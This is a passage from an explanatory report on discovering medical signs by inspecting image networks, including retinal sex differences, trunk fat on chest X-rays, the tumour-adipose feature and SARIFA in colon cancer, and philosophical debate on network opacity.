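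The evidence is most consistent for colour. The weaker green in men fits the darker area that Delavari and colleagues found, because software that converts a colour photograph to shades of grey gives green the most weight. Lang and colleagues found a similar feature when they applied StylEx to a network that recognised sex with an AUC of 0.94. Making the blood vessels of the choroid (a layer behind the retina) more visible raised the network's score for "male".

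Lang and colleagues' panel said this was the opposite of what earlier research suggested, and suspected that the men and women in their British data differed in eye length, short sight or pigmentation. The earlier research the panel cited was about the thickness of the choroid. But Yamashita and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that men's choroids are thinner, so that the large vessels show through and redden the photograph. The British and Japanese data therefore agree on the visible feature, and the conflict is mainly over the explanation.

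Dieck and colleagues found no difference in colour, probably because they had evened out the colours before training their network. The network's predictions for the processed photographs overlapped little with those for the originals, which suggests that colour had been useful. Preparing images for a network can therefore remove a feature before anyone looks for it.

Dieck and colleagues covered small parts of 120 photographs to find out which areas the network used. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of them, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half. They also marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions largely overlapped between the sexes. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed the course of the vessels leaving the disc. The angles between these vessels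 differed between men and women. Yamashita and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from earlier research on the shape of the eye, and arriving at the same feature by two different routes makes it more credible.

The evidence on the number of vessels is weaker. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) found no significant sex difference in the density of vessels in the macula, and described earlier results as inconsistent. This doesn't directly contradict Delavari and colleagues, who counted the branches of larger vessels across the whole photograph. But in their 400 photographs, vessels covered the same share of the retina in both sexes, so men's vessels are unlikely to be both longer and thicker, although the altered images had suggested they were.

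*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) also supports a bodily cause. The researchers photographed the retinas of 109 children at one school every year. A formula based on 54 measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. A difference that appears in the same children around puberty is hard to attribute to the camera. The evidence for individual features is weaker, because only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls at the oldest age, and two or three would be expected to do so by chance.

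### Checking for other explanations

A feature may pass every test on new patients and still reflect something else that differs between the groups. The Kumejima studies show how to check for this. The researchers combined 42 measurements into an index that runs from 0 for the most typically male retina to 1 for the most typically female. Among all 1,653 people, taller people tended to have more masculine retinas, with a correlation of −0.40 between the index and height. The correlation was only 0.01 among men alone and −0.04 among women alone, so the overall correlation arose only because men are taller than women.

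The same thing happened with smoking. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) found a more masculine index in smokers, but 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women. Within each sex, the difference disappeared. The index was also more feminine in women with diabetes than in other women. The P-value was 0.017, and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the nine comparisons made would set the limit for this one at 0.0167. When the researchers put all the factors into one formula, only sex remained significant.

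Eye length, by contrast, was correlated with the index within each sex (−0.12 in men and −0.13 in women), and men's eyes were longer on average (23.7 mm against 23.3 mm). Some of the apparent sex differences may therefore be effects of eye length. For example, a camera that covers a fixed angle captures slightly more of the retina in a longer eye, which could by itself add branches to the picture. Delavari and colleagues scaled some measurements by the distance from the disc to the fovea, but their tests did not adjust for eye length.

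Researchers can also test the network on people who lack the suspected cause. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random. Dieck and colleagues wondered whether this left a patchy pattern in the retina that the network could detect. They ran the network on 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and therefore no such pattern. It still classified 33 as female, so they rejected the idea.

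### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to see the features. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants first looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one man's retina and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, starting with a short presentation that described and illustrated the features, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each. Finally, they judged 100 pairs again without feedback.

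| Group | Correct before training | Correct during practice | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

These percentages can be compared directly with a network's AUC, which is the fraction of random pairs of one man's and one woman's photograph in which the network scores the man's higher. Answering 66% of pairs correctly therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.66. The study's own network had reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73, and the best of the networks trained on much larger collections had reached 0.93 or more. The photographs differed from study to study, so small gaps between these figures mean little, but people clearly remained far behind the best networks.

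Delavari and colleagues say the result is consistent with people having picked up everything the small network had learned. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because a person and a network can be right about different photographs.

The five confirmed features may not account for the whole improvement. If they were independent, the formula used earlier for combining cues would give a difference of √(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²), or 0.55 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.65. Counting the three overlapping vessel measurements as one lowers the AUC to 0.62. People did slightly better, so they may have picked up other cues during practice. This comparison assumes that the photographs they saw resembled the 400 used for verification.

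Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Practice alone might have been enough. The radiologists whom Weiss and colleagues trained learned to predict death by seeing films and outcomes, without being told what to look for. Delavari and colleagues could have given one group only the practice and another a presentation about features that had failed verification. People may have scored higher during practice because the pairs were easier or because they were getting feedback.

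An earlier attempt at teaching went less well. Dieck and colleagues published an online quiz with a tutorial on the angles between vessels, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54% correct, although the best reached about 70%. They judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, 66% correct on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, so most of the gap between the two experiments remains. Teaching several features together may work better than teaching one, or a supervised session may hold people's attention better than a website.

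In both experiments, ophthalmologists did no better than other people after training. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sorting day-old chicks by sex, which people thought took years of experience to learn. Novices quickly did as well as professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, so finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

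Researchers have also taught people concepts from a chess-playing network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (published in a journal in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and became better at solving positions that illustrated them. Four is a very small sample, but these were among the best players in the world, so there was less they could have learned from ordinary teaching. Chess also makes this kind of discovery much easier, because the board shows everything that matters to the game and anyone can check an idea by playing the position out. A doctor who learns a new sign from a network has to follow patients to check it.

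### An order for the tests

Taken together, these studies suggest an order in which to test a candidate feature, with the cheaper steps mostly first.

1. **Describe it.** The description has to be specific enough for two people to measure the same thing. "More prominent vessels" could mean thicker, longer, darker or more branched ones, and these did not all hold up.
2. **Measure it without the network.** Otherwise every later result depends on the network, as it still does for I87, the unexplained feature in abdominal scans.
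3. **Test it on new patients.** The researchers should fix the direction and the number of tests beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, a single two-sided test needs about 430 people, and more if it is one of many.
4. **Adjust for confounders.** Comparing people within each sex was enough to explain away height and smoking on Kumejima. For a disease, researchers would match patients on age, scanner and treatment as well.
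5. **Replicate it elsewhere.** All 500 of Delavari and colleagues' test photographs came from the hospital that had supplied part of the training data, so a habit of that hospital's photographers could have passed both rounds.
6. **Alter it and run the network.** This shows whether the feature helps to explain the network's success. Darkening the area around the disc in real photographs would be easy, but adding realistic branches would need an image generator. A feature that fails this test may still be a real sign.
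7. **Teach it.** People should judge images they have not seen before, and a comparison group should get the same practice without the description.

A list of candidate features begins with a description, which people have usually supplied so far. Lang and colleagues used a panel, while Dieck and colleagues looked through photographs themselves. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) again used networks trained to recognise sex, to look for differences between men and women with diabetic eye disease. Delavari and colleagues accept that describing the features is subjective. Their own list left out differences in the macula, which earlier studies had pointed to. They argue that scientists have always started from subjective observations and that the tests serve to correct them.

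Language models have begun to do some of this work, as in Holland and colleagues' naming of features and *RadDiff*'s comparisons of X-rays. For retinal disease, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) still list language models as future work in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review of programs that search for unusual features. A language model could propose a thousand features as easily as Delavari and colleagues proposed 14, but testing them all would require a much stricter threshold for significance. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the smallest P-value falls from 0.0036 with 14 tests to 0.00005 with a thousand, so detecting a difference as small as the ones in the retina would require nearly twice as many patients.

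## Which medical findings have come from inspecting image networks?

Researchers have tested the retinal differences between men and women more thoroughly than most features that networks have suggested for a disease. The best-supported medical finding comes from slides of colon cancer, where researchers inspecting a network noticed that tumour cells lying next to fat were important. Networks can predict diabetes and death fairly well from chest X-rays, but this work has not yet led to an established new sign that radiologists could look for.

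### Diabetes on a chest X-ray

Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes with a blood test and have no reason to look for it on a chest X-ray. Pyrros, Borstelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunistic detection of type 2 diabetes using deep learning*, trained a network to detect it on chest X-rays from 160,244 patients at clinics in suburban Chicago. On 9,943 later patients from the same clinics, the network reached an AUC of 0.84. A formula that used only facts such as age, sex, body mass index and neighbourhood poverty reached 0.79. Adding those facts to the network's score raised the AUC only to 0.85, so the network had probably already picked up most of the useful information in them. At a hospital in Atlanta, the network's AUC was 0.77.

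The network could not have relied on some common shortcuts, because all the patients were outpatients and Pyrros and colleagues used no films that came from portable machines or showed breathing tubes.

The researchers covered small parts of the films in turn and found that the network relied most on the central chest, lower neck, upper abdomen and armpits, both in their own films and in those from Atlanta. They then used a second network to redraw films so that the diabetes score gradually rose. This mainly changed the soft tissue of the central chest, the upper abdomen and the area above the collarbones, and the appearance of the ribs and collarbones. They concluded that the network was mainly detecting fat in the trunk.

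This is plausible because fat around the internal organs is a known risk factor for diabetes. People of normal weight can also have a lot of it, which could explain why the network worked well in people aged 35 to 70 with a body mass index below 25. Its AUC in that group was 0.89, although only 79 people in the group had diabetes.

But Pyrros and colleagues did not measure anyone's fat. The centre of the chest also tends to look wider in older people with diseased arteries, as the panel in the StylEx study noted, and the patients with well-controlled diabetes were on average 15 years older than those without the disease. It is even less clear why the bones look different. Fat might be obscuring them, or the cause might be age or bone loss. Some patients with a chest X-ray also have a CT scan, on which software can measure fat directly. Researchers could use those scans to check whether the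 network's score rises with fat among people of the same age, and whether the score still predicts diabetes after adjusting for fat.

Lagari, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, tested the same network on 39,908 patients of a hospital in Chicago itself. These patients were poorer than the original ones, and just over half were Black. The network's AUC was 0.792, compared with 0.609 for body mass index alone. Lagari and colleagues take this as evidence that the network does more than recognise obesity. It probably does, but networks can also estimate age and sex from a film. Age, sex, race and neighbourhood poverty alone gave an AUC of 0.744, and adding body mass index raised it to 0.766. Adding the network's score to all of these raised it to 0.808, a much smaller gain than the network's advantage over body mass index alone.

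The network was worse at predicting who would develop diabetes later. Its AUC for new diagnoses within three years was 0.695, against 0.677 for predictions from the patients' recorded facts. Lagari and colleagues suggest this may be because the signs of having diabetes differ from the signs of being at risk of it. If so, the network may partly be detecting what the disease or its treatment has done to the body. Lagari and colleagues also repeat the 2023 study's explanation about fat, but they did not measure fat either.

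Even if a CT study confirmed that explanation, doctors would learn only that a chest X-ray shows a risk factor they already knew about. This could be useful for screening, since many people have chest X-rays for other reasons, but it would not be a new fact about diabetes.

Lu and colleagues' network for predicting death did not lead to a hypothesis as specific as the one about trunk fat. Raghu, Lu and colleagues later trained a network to estimate an apparent age, which expresses a similar risk, and people who looked older than they were on film tended to die sooner. An apparent age is easy to explain to a patient, but it summarises many properties of the film, so a radiologist cannot check it by measuring any one of them.

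### Tumour cells next to fat

After an operation for colon cancer, pathologists stain thin slices of the tumour and examine them under a microscope. In stage II, the tumour has grown deep into or through the bowel wall, and in stage III it has also reached nearby lymph nodes. Only a small share of stage II patients benefit from chemotherapy after surgery, so doctors want better ways to tell who is at high risk.

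In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides from 3,652 stage II and III cases in Graz, Austria. The label was whether and when the patient died of the cancer, and nobody marked which parts of the tissue mattered. During training, the network combined 16 randomly chosen patches from in and around each tumour into one risk score.

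For each death in the training data, the training program compared the score f of the patient who died with the scores of everyone still under observation at that time. It adjusted the network to increase the fraction exp(f) / Σ exp(fⱼ), where the sum covers all of those patients, including the one who died. If three patients remain and all score 0, the fraction for the next one to die is 1/3. If that patient scores 1 and the others 0, the fraction is 2.72/4.72, or 0.58. Patients who were alive when doctors last saw them also contribute to training, because they count in the sum until then.

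The network predicted death from the cancer within five years with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 in two further groups of patients from Graz. Nine facts doctors already record, such as tumour depth and spread to lymph nodes, accounted for only 18% of the variation in its scores.

To explain the rest, Wulczyn and colleagues used a separate network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort patches of tumour into 200 groups. They then calculated how much of each patient's tumour fell into each group. These 200 amounts accounted for 73% of the variation in risk scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the amounts accounted for about 60%, and three pathologists described what the patches in each of those ten groups had in common. Describing a feature is much easier from a large set of similar patches than from a bright area on a single heatmap.

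The patches in the highest-scoring group showed small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells close to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. The network gave these patches an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. Patches showing tumour inside blood or lymph vessels, a known bad sign, scored 1.03.

They also tested TAF directly against survival. The amount of TAF in a patient's tumour predicted death from the cancer with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, close to the results for the whole network. TAF still predicted survival among patients whose tumours had reached the same recorded depth. Depth matters because much of the fat around the bowel lies outside its muscular wall, so TAF could have shown only that the tumour had grown through the wall, which pathologists already record.

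Five people then judged whether each of 200 patches showed TAF. The two pathologists agreed with the computer's grouping on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the three people who were not tissue pathologists agreed slightly more often, on 90.0% to 95.5%. However, recognising TAF in a small patch is easier than grading a whole tumour, and a computer made all the measurements for the survival results.

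### Pathologists take over the measurement

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists in Monza, Italy, do this step without a computer. The pathologists studied example patches and practised on old cases, then examined slides from 258 other patients through ordinary microscopes without knowing the patients' outcomes. They graded TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

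They gave 72% of tumours the same grade out of four, and agreed for 90% on whether TAF was widespread. Because TAF was not widespread in most tumours, two people could often agree by chance. A measure called kappa corrects for this, and equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which they agreed and c is the share expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Earlier studies with the standard stain found kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour inside blood or lymph vessels, a feature pathologists routinely report.

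The survival results were more mixed. L'Imperio and colleagues had decided beforehand to count a tumour as positive if TAF appeared in several places or was widespread. After adjustment for stage, patients with positive tumours died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For death from the cancer itself, which the original network had learned to predict, the ratio was 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62), so this result could be due to chance. Only 36 of the 123 deaths counted as cancer deaths, which left little data.

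Widespread TAF was more clearly linked to survival. Patients with it died of any cause at 1.87 times the rate of patients with no TAF, and of the cancer at 2.29 times the rate. Patients with TAF in one place or in several places did no worse than those without it, though there were only 57 such patients. The risk may therefore rise only when TAF is widespread.

Pathologists in the study learned to recognize a feature that had been found by inspecting a network, measured it with a microscope at a hospital in another country, and found that it predicted survival. Several members of the original team took part, so the group was not fully independent.

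### The same sign, found without a network

In 2021, the year TAF was published, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a very similar sign they had noticed under the microscope. They called it SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas". A tumour is SARIFA-positive if a tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, touches fat cells at the tumour's edge with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between.

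Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared SARIFA with TAF. They looked for SARIFA in 175 of the patches that the original study had labelled as TAF, and found it in 67%. All 25 of the most typical TAF patches showed it, and none of 125 patches without TAF did. In many of the TAF patches without SARIFA, a thin layer of other tissue separated the tumour from the fat. A few TAF patches contained no tumour next to the fat, only inflammation or small clumps of nerve cells that resemble tumour.

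Reitsam and colleagues then examined 138 SARIFA-negative American tumours. About a third had TAF, but those patients did not have significantly worse outcomes than the rest. This suggests that direct contact with fat is what matters, and that the human definition was more precise than the computer's grouping. But with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

There is now much more evidence for SARIFA than for TAF. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined the results of earlier studies. Among 5,932 patients in seven groups, those with SARIFA-positive tumours died of the cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01), after adjustment for other risk factors. The results varied little between groups, and some of the data came from Finnish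 and German teams outside Augsburg. However, Reitsam and Märkl helped develop SARIFA, and there were too few studies to check whether negative results had gone unpublished.

Studies of other networks have also implicated fat. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) found that the group of patches most strongly linked to spread into the lymph nodes showed inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells. This feature is related to TAF but not identical to it, and only 11 of the 35 published examples met the definition of SARIFA. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients whose risk a network had scored from slides stained with H&E, the standard stain. Direct contact between tumour and fat was more common among patients the network rated high-risk, as were several signs that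 pathologists already use.

Contact between tumour and fat is therefore a well-supported sign of a poor outlook. The case shows that inspecting a network can lead to a real sign that was not yet part of routine practice. But most of the support comes from a version of the sign that pathologists found by eye, so a network may not have been needed to discover it.

### From a sign to a treatment decision

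Doctors cannot decide whom to treat using only a sign that predicts death, because high-risk patients may not respond to the treatment. Reitsam and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which chemotherapy after surgery was associated with longer survival in SARIFA-positive patients, but with less benefit or none in the others. The study does not establish that chemotherapy should be reserved for SARIFA-positive patients, because the difference in benefit between the groups was not statistically significant. Chemotherapy was also not assigned at random, so the patients who received it may have been healthier to begin with.

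All the SARIFA studies that Reitsam and colleagues combined used past cases, and the researchers call for studies that follow new patients. Ideally, pathologists would grade each tumour at surgery, and a trial would then assign chemotherapy at random within each group. Pathologists would also need an agreed way of scoring TAF, since its link with survival in Monza depended on the amount present. SARIFA is simpler to score because a single area of contact is enough.

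Hospitals could use a network's risk score without learning a new medical sign from it. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* (2025) reports interim results for CAPAI, a model that combines pathology with AI. In a Dutch study of colon cancer patients who had not received chemotherapy, CAPAI placed nearly half in a low-risk group with favourable survival. If further results hold up, doctors could use such a score to spare patients chemotherapy.

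### Breast cancer and knee pain

Mirai is a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram. In 2024 Donnelly and colleagues tested whether it mainly compares the two breasts. They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's early layers but replaces the later ones with a calculation of how much the left and right breasts differ at matching positions. AsymMirai reached an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai.

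The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so they shared roughly half of their variation. Differences between the breasts could therefore explain much, but not all, of Mirai's predictions. Radiologists already look for asymmetry, but the kind that predicts cancer years ahead might be new. AsymMirai provides no verbal definition of it. The model compares the breasts using Mirai's internal features, so a radiologist can see where they differ most but cannot yet measure the difference without the network.

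The knee network of Pierson and colleagues (2021) addressed a gap in medical knowledge by explaining racial differences in pain much better than the standard arthritis grades did. If the network is detecting damage that the grades miss, some Black patients may not be getting knee replacements because their X-rays look too healthy. But nobody has identified the feature it uses, so surgeons cannot look for it. Hill's team later predicted beer drinking from images in the same collection, so an accurate prediction of pain from these X-rays does not prove that the network has found damage in the joint.

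Two companies, Goodfire and Prima Mente, inspected a model that analyses fragments of DNA circulating in the blood rather than images. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments to recognise Alzheimer's disease. Laboratories can measure these lengths without the model, so other groups can test whether they are linked to the disease in new patients.

### Retinal scans in macular degeneration

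Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina and is a common cause of blindness in old age. Eye doctors monitor it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to scan the retina's layers in three dimensions. Two groups have looked for new signs of the disease in these scans by training networks without labels, so that existing medical categories could not limit what the networks learned.

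*Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* (Waldstein, Seeböck and colleagues, 2020) used 54,900 retinal scans from 1,094 patients. A network compressed each vertical column of a scan from 1,024 brightness values to 20 numbers, and a second network redrew the column from those numbers. It could do this well only if the 20 numbers captured the most common patterns in the retina. The researchers then compared each number's average over the scan with the patient's eyesight and with known signs of disease.

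Some of the features were familiar. One had a correlation of 0.73 with the thickness of the retina and also followed pockets of fluid, which doctors already measure. Another was stronger in patients with poor eyesight and seemed to mark scar-like material under the retina. A third, called a4, matched nothing the specialists knew of in the literature. It was stronger in patients with better eyesight, and its correlation with vision in dim light was 0.36.

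Waldstein and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. Even if they had divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 160, for 20 features and eight measurements, a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant in a group this large. A more serious problem is that a4 may have an ordinary explanation. It followed the large blood vessels of the choroid, behind the retina, and was weaker when the known signs of disease were stronger. Fluid and scar tissue can block light on its way to the choroid, so a4 might partly measure how little disease lies in front of those vessels. Comparing patients with the same amount of fluid and scarring would help to settle this.

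The paper also reports that 20 numbers summarising the whole scan predicted eyesight better than conventional measurements. Its abstract gives the result for eyesight in dim light, where the new numbers accounted for 46% of the variation and the conventional measurements for 29%. With only 109 test patients, that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The difference for ordinary eyesight was smaller, 29% against 20%, but just significant (p = 0.04). On 100 scans from another set of patients, the new numbers accounted for 21% of the variation.

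In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 46,496 images from 3,456 adults and sorted the images into 30 groups based on similarities in the network's internal features. Two teams of retinal specialists, working separately, then spent an hour and a half describing what the images in each group had in common. Both teams saw clear characteristics in 27 groups and related 23 of these to macular degeneration. Seven showed signs that doctors already use to grade the disease.

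The other 16 showed combinations or subtypes that were unknown, only recently proposed, or not yet part of any grading system. Not all 16 are discoveries, because specialists may know a sign well even if no grading system includes it. For example, some groups separated fluid within the retina from fluid beneath it, a distinction doctors already make. In a simulation, the groups predicted late-stage disease better than the standard grades did, so they are useful candidates for a finer grading system even if few of the individual signs turn out to be new.

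### Men and women with diabetic eye disease

*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) comes from the group that tested retinal sex differences in healthy eyes. It used 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. Two versions of a network predicted the patients' sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75.

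The heatmaps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the maps had highlighted similar areas in both sexes. The researchers suggested that diabetic women might be at higher risk of macular swelling, and diabetic men at higher risk of proliferative retinopathy, an advanced stage in which abnormal new vessels grow.

This goes well beyond the evidence. The network learned to recognise sex, which it could do without using signs of diabetes. The maps also show only the parts of each image that supported the network's prediction. If the macula contains the best evidence that an eye is a woman's, and the vessels the best evidence that it is a man's, the maps for women and men will differ even if the disease is the same in both. The researchers had matched the men and women for severity, so they could not use their photographs to check whether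 proliferative disease is more common in men.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly, without a network, by following men and women with diabetes and counting how many develop each complication. The paper says it needs further research, and a follow-up study is under way, according to DMCBH, the Vancouver brain research centre where one of the paper's researchers works.

### What rediscovery shows about a method

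Most of the features that these studies named with confidence were already known or closely related to something known. These results are still a useful check on the method. When a network never given the label "fluid" produces a feature that tracks fluid, the method has evidently found something real in the scans. If it had missed fluid, there would be little reason to trust the less familiar features it found.

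Rediscovering known signs is weaker evidence that a method can find subtle ones. The signs doctors know are mostly easy to see, and those are also the easiest for a computer to find. According to Wittmann and colleagues, programs that search retinal images for anything unusual mainly find established signs with strong contrast and clear edges, and have trouble with fainter ones. A method could therefore find every known sign and still miss most of the unknown ones.

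It also gives little evidence of how many of the unfamiliar features are false. Finding seven known signs in one set of groups does not make the other 16 correct. Wesp and colleagues could have mixed some groups from an untrained network into their naming test, which would have helped to show how far to trust the specialists' descriptions.

TAF was a harder test than most rediscoveries because the pathologists could not match it to SARIFA, which was not yet an established sign. The two groups reached similar descriptions independently, and only one of them used a network.

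The table compares the cases. A feature counts as measured independently only if someone has scored it without the network that suggested it.

| What researchers predicted | Feature they named | Measured independently? | Replicated? | Did doctors learn it? | Has it changed care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, from chest X-rays | Fat in the trunk | No | The prediction, but not the feature | No | No evidence of this |
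| Death, from chest X-rays | None specific enough to measure | No | The prediction, in a second trial | Two radiologists learned to predict death, but without a named sign | No evidence of this |
| Death from colon cancer, from tissue slides | Tumour cells next to fat (TAF) | Yes, by pathologists with microscopes | Partly for TAF; repeatedly for the similar sign SARIFA | Yes | Not yet; trials in new patients are needed |
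| Breast cancer, from mammograms | Difference between left and right breasts | No, the calculation still uses the network | Not established | Doctors already looked for asymmetry | No evidence of this |
| Knee pain, from X-rays | None | No | Not established | No | No evidence of this |
| Eyesight in macular degeneration, from retinal scans | a4, a pattern involving vessels behind the retina | No | Not established for a4 itself | No | No evidence of this |
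| No label; groups of similar retinal scans | 16 groups beyond the standard grading signs | No, though two teams described the groups separately | Not established | Specialists could describe them | No evidence of this |
| Sex of patients with diabetic eye disease | Only regions: the macula in women, the disc and outer vessels in men | No | No, a follow-up is under way | No | No |

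## Does naming the feature amount to understanding the disease?

A pathologist who has learned to recognise tumour cells next to fat can tell which colon cancers are more dangerous without knowing why the fat matters, or whether the fat itself matters. Researchers can therefore name a feature and test it successfully without being able to explain the disease. Philosophers of science disagree about how much a neural network can add to an explanation and what else researchers would need to know.

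### Is the network's obscurity the obstacle?

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher at Utrecht University, argues that when researchers fail to understand a disease with the help of a network, the obstacle is mostly "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the disease, rather than ignorance of how the network works. Räz and Beisbart (2022) reconstruct this argument in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* in order to attack it. Suppose a climate model has to calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Programmers can write this calculation in several ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one they chose, as long as the results are correct. Sullivan thinks much of what happens inside a network is unimportant in the same way, provided researchers know how it was trained and have checked roughly what it relies on, for example with heatmaps.

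One of Sullivan's examples is a network that recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low and the network can help them understand skin lesions. A network that predicts many diseases from medical records is equally opaque, but much less is known about why its predictions work, so it offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning a possible cause that researchers still have to confirm.

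The audit of skin classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues is a difficult case for Sullivan's view. The link between moles and melanoma was well established, yet some of the classifiers responded to how pink the photograph was. Reading about moles would not have revealed this. Sullivan could reply that the missing evidence still concerned the link between the classifiers and the disease. But then researchers sometimes have to inspect the network to reduce link uncertainty, which makes the two obstacles hard to separate.

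Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. A factorial has a short rule that works for every number, whereas nobody can state such a rule for what a network computes. Even with black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels allow about 10²³⁶ possible images, and the standard collection labels only 70,000. Heatmaps don't supply such a rule, because each one describes how the network responds to small changes in a single image. Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can give people a weak kind of understanding, such as a grasp of which things go together, but not an explanation of why they do.

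Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares networks to toy models, highly simplified models that teach scientists something without resembling the real thing. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that this comparison overstates how much networks explain. In Jensen's view, the main uncertainty is "mechanism uncertainty", meaning that researchers don't know the causal mechanism behind the associations a network learns. The network's connection to the world is less in doubt, because it learns from real data. On this view networks are phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it.

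The diabetes network of Pyrros and colleagues fits Jensen's description better than Sullivan's. Its predictions held up at other hospitals, but nobody has established what in the body produces the signs it detects.

### When the network only makes suggestions

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity does little harm if researchers use the network only to find hypotheses and then justify them by other means. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were related to an algebraic one called the signature. A network predicted the signature from the geometry with 78% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, so a relationship probably existed. Gradients showed that three geometric properties mattered most to the prediction. The mathematicians used these three to guess a formula, found counterexamples,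 corrected the formula and proved it. Anyone can check the proof without knowing a network was involved.

Duede's other example is closer to medicine because it does not involve a proof. A network achieved an AUC of 0.85 in predicting where earthquake aftershocks would occur, while the best existing theory reached 0.583. Researchers compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions, although none was an input to the network. Geophysicists could then judge the improved theory by their usual standards.

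The tumour-adipose feature (TAF) was similarly found using a network and then examined by pathologists under the microscope. Their evidence would be just as good without the original network.

But nobody can yet measure I87, the unexplained feature in abdominal scans, without the network. Duede's defence of opaque networks therefore covers a medical feature only once someone can measure it independently. Duede also accepts that opacity is a problem when a doctor bases a diagnosis on the network's output.

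### Asking a question the network can answer

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (journal version 2024), think that researchers often confuse auditing a model, to learn how it behaves even on images that would never occur, with using it to learn about the world. For the second purpose, they say, a scientist should first define a quantity without mentioning the model, then show that a perfect model would reveal it, because a real model can't reveal what a perfect one wouldn't.

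Suppose researchers want to know how heart width relates to death. They could estimate P(death | w), the share of people with heart width w who die within twelve years. A perfect network would give each film x its true risk, m(x) = P(death | x). Because heart width can be measured on the film, averaging these risks over all films with width w gives P(death | w) = E[m(X) | W = w]. If four films show hearts of the same width and have risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.25. Researchers could get a similar figure by counting deaths, but with the network they can also use films from people whose outcomes they don't know.

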